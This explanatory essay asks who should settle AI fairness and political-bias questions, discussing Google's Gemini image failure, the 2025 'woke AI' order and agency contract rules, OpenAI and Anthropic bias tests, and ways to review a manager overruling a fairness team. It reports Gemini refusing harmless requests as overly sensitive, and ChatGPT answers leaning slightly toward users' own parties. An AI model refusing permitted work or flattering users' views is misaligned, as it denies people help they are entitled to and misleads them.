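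The premises seem right, but they give a product manager no more moral authority than a fairness researcher, and the manager has a bigger stake in the launch. Specialists also know how each definition would affect each group, and whoever makes the choice needs that information. The argument supports having an accountable person choose openly, before anyone has seen the results.

Senior executives have a better claim to decide than a fairness team does. They see costs that the team may not, such as a security problem that its proposed fix would create. They also take the blame when a product fails, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for a decision that someone else made.

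This argument is weakest for the kind of harm that fairness teams look for, because executives answer mainly for failures that customers, journalists or shareholders notice. Anyone could see that some of the pictures from Google's image generator were absurd. But a speech recognizer that fails more often on one accent produces scattered complaints about what look like ordinary mistakes, so an executive may never have to answer for the gap unless somebody measures it and tells people.

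### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. About three weeks later, it stopped the tool from making pictures of people because some were historically inaccurate or offensive. This is the best-known failed attempt to make an AI product more diverse.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature, which ran on a model called Imagen 2, to avoid the failings of earlier image generators. He also wrote that Google had users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. But he said a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what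 the user asked for.

Raghavan identified two faults. Google had tuned the generator to vary the people it drew but had not allowed for requests where variety would clearly be wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

An average can hide the first fault. Suppose testers use 1,000 prompts, of which 950 leave a person's appearance open and 50 ask for historical figures such as Vikings. Before the tuning, the generator shows a range of people for 200 of the open prompts and none of the historical ones. Afterward it does so for 900 open prompts and 40 historical ones. The share rises from 20 to 94 percent, but it includes 40 historical prompts for which the pictures are false. To catch the fault, the testers would have to score historical prompts separately, as a fairness team scores groups of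 people separately. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but did not describe the tests Google had run before the launch.

He also didn't say which team had designed the tuning. Fairness specialists may have proposed it, and executives may have deferred to them too readily. Product engineers may have added it without asking a specialist, or specialists may have warned about historical prompts and lost the argument. The company's explanation fits all of these possibilities. The following week, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report on Michigan Public's website (2024). He promised structural changes and "improved launch processes", which suggests that the pre-launch review was inadequate but doesn't show whose advice Google followed.

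The case is therefore good evidence that a measure meant to increase diversity needs as much testing as any other change. An executive who had seen the false pictures in advance would have been right to block the tuning, whoever proposed it. But the case is very weak evidence that fairness teams give bad advice, because nobody outside Google knows what advice its fairness staff gave.

### The order against "woke AI"

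On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which includes an example that closely matches the Gemini case. Trump wrote that a major AI model had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings because its training put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy.

Raghavan's explanation also involved tuning for diversity, but he called the result a mistake in handling exceptions, not a deliberate sacrifice of accuracy. Google had an obvious interest in that explanation. The order contains no evidence about what the developers intended.

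The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be nonpartisan and bars its developers from deliberately building in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies to government purchases, and Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

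Its description of DEI covers much of what fairness teams do. It includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could apply to Gemini's tuning but also to a modest correction that stops a model from drawing nearly every doctor as a man. It also lists unconscious bias and intersectionality, which is the usual term for looking at combined groups, such as the darker-skinned women in the *Gender Shades* study. Yet it also includes discrimination by race or sex, which fairness teams exist to find.

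The order's supporters reasonably argue that deciding how many women should appear in pictures of doctors is a value judgment, and that a company that makes it secretly is deciding for millions of people. In research summarized by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors also found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the instructions made many models more neutral in ways that more users trusted. Perceived slant does not prove inaccuracy, since people may see a correct answer as partisan, but a company that sells to the whole public has good reason to care about it.

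Critics of neutrality as a standard reply that leaving a system alone is also a choice. One person who worked on Facebook's hate speech project told the Post that a company that does nothing to counter structural racism in society will "always end up amplifying it". "Always" is too strong, but a model that learns from biased labels reproduces their bias unless somebody intervenes. The order could also be accused of taking a political side, because it names only DEI as an example of ideological dogma.

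### What federal buyers require in December 2026

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". He gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. Sellers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests that compare answers to politically opposed prompts.

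Agencies have since put this into practice differently:

| Buyer and date | What the seller must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, May 2026 | Avoid favoring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, and test for bias | Give written notice and time to correct the problem, then withhold payment, suspend features or end the contract |
| General Services Administration (GSA), October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" to produce factual, objective answers | Test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend use at any time |
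| Pentagon, October 2026 | Supply documents showing compliance, with details that vary by purchase | Put standard language on the principles into contracts |

The GSA, which buys products for much of the government, softened its rules the most. In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops that term, along with the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19 as a temporary departure from the agency's regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

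The Pentagon took the opposite approach a day later. Its contracting chief told staff that they had to comply with the White House directives but could adapt the wording to each purchase, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). As of December 2026, the order remains in force, but contract terms differ between agencies. Vought's guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

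None of these rules forbids companies from looking for unfair treatment of social groups. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires sellers to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". As a result, a policy that began as an attack on "woke AI" now gives some companies a contractual reason to do fairness testing. Correcting unfair treatment is riskier, because an official could treat an adjustment to who appears in a model's pictures as an ideological judgment. A seller can reduce that risk by telling users about the adjustment.

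### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

Companies that sell chatbots now measure political even-handedness with methods much like those of fairness teams. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an angry liberal one through a neutral one to an angry conservative one.

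Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one legitimate side more fully than another, and refusing to answer without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

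OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, up to 10 percent of political responses could be biased. A fairness researcher would want the rate among political responses, for the same reason they wouldn't use an average over all users to judge how a system treats a small group.

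Anthropic instead asks a model for help with opposite sides of the same issue, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, and compares the depth, engagement and evidence in the two answers. The test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. These were the even-handedness scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
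| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison was not quite equal. Anthropic gave its own models their usual background instructions, which told them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. In a check, GPT-5 agreed with that grader on 92 percent of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. The two AI graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

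The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, reports that Anthropic gave three of its 5.5 models 99 percent for even-handedness in October. The site tested two of them itself, and they passed 34 to 36 of 36 mirror-prompt pairs. A sample that small can't confirm the company's figure, since even a perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 8 percent.

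That same autumn, a research studio called Convovo told models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92 percent of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which it said doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

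Researchers at Princeton had 160 people ask election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, which gives OpenAI's objection some support. But when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly toward the user's own party. The shift was a tenth of a standard deviation, and the analysis is preliminary. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests would not detect this shift because they send isolated prompts to a model.

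These results are compatible, because a model can strongly favor one party when forced to choose, almost never volunteer a choice, and still flatter its users a little. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so somebody has to decide which questions those are. Measuring political neutrality therefore involves value judgments, as measuring fairness does. An executive who rejects a fairness finding because it depends on a value judgment would need another reason to treat a finding of political bias differently.

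### What would make a refusal defensible?

Suppose a fairness team asks a product manager to hold back a speech recognizer that gets 12 percent of words wrong for people with one accent and 6 percent wrong for everyone else. The manager wants to release it anyway. Outsiders may never agree whether releasing it is right, but they can ask whether the manager made the decision in a way that would expose a mistake.

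Before overruling the team, the manager should write down the reasons, including who will bear the harm and for how long. The reasons should be specific enough to check later, such as "We expect an update in March to cut the gap from six points to three" rather than "The delay would cost too much." The team's original finding should stay in the file unedited, with the manager's answer beside it. Lawyers may object that a plaintiff could obtain such a record. That risk is real, but a record of a serious reason could also help the company show that it had not ignored the problem.

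Someone other than the original researchers should be able to repeat the measurement. If the data is too private to publish, another team could do this. Anthropic went further with its political test, releasing the prompts and the grader's instructions so that competitors could rerun it and challenge the method. Replication also protects the company, because it is the best way to expose a wrong finding.

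The manager should also measure the effects of the option the company is turning down. If retraining the recognizer for six weeks would lower the error rate for the accent to 8 percent without changing everyone else's, the manager has to decide whether the improvement is worth six weeks, but if retraining would raise everyone else's error rate to 7 percent, the question becomes which users should bear the errors. The measurement may also show that the fix has almost no downside, as LinkedIn's test of re-ranking did. If a full experiment is too expensive, a trial on a small share of users may be enough.

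Finally, the fairness team should be able to appeal to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Appeals take time, so a company might allow them only for gaps above an agreed size and require an answer within two weeks. For its product teams, a company could adapt the Department of Energy's contract clause, which combines written notice with a deadline for correction and consequences for missing it. If the gap was still six points when the March update arrived, the manager would have to fix it or defend the refusal again.
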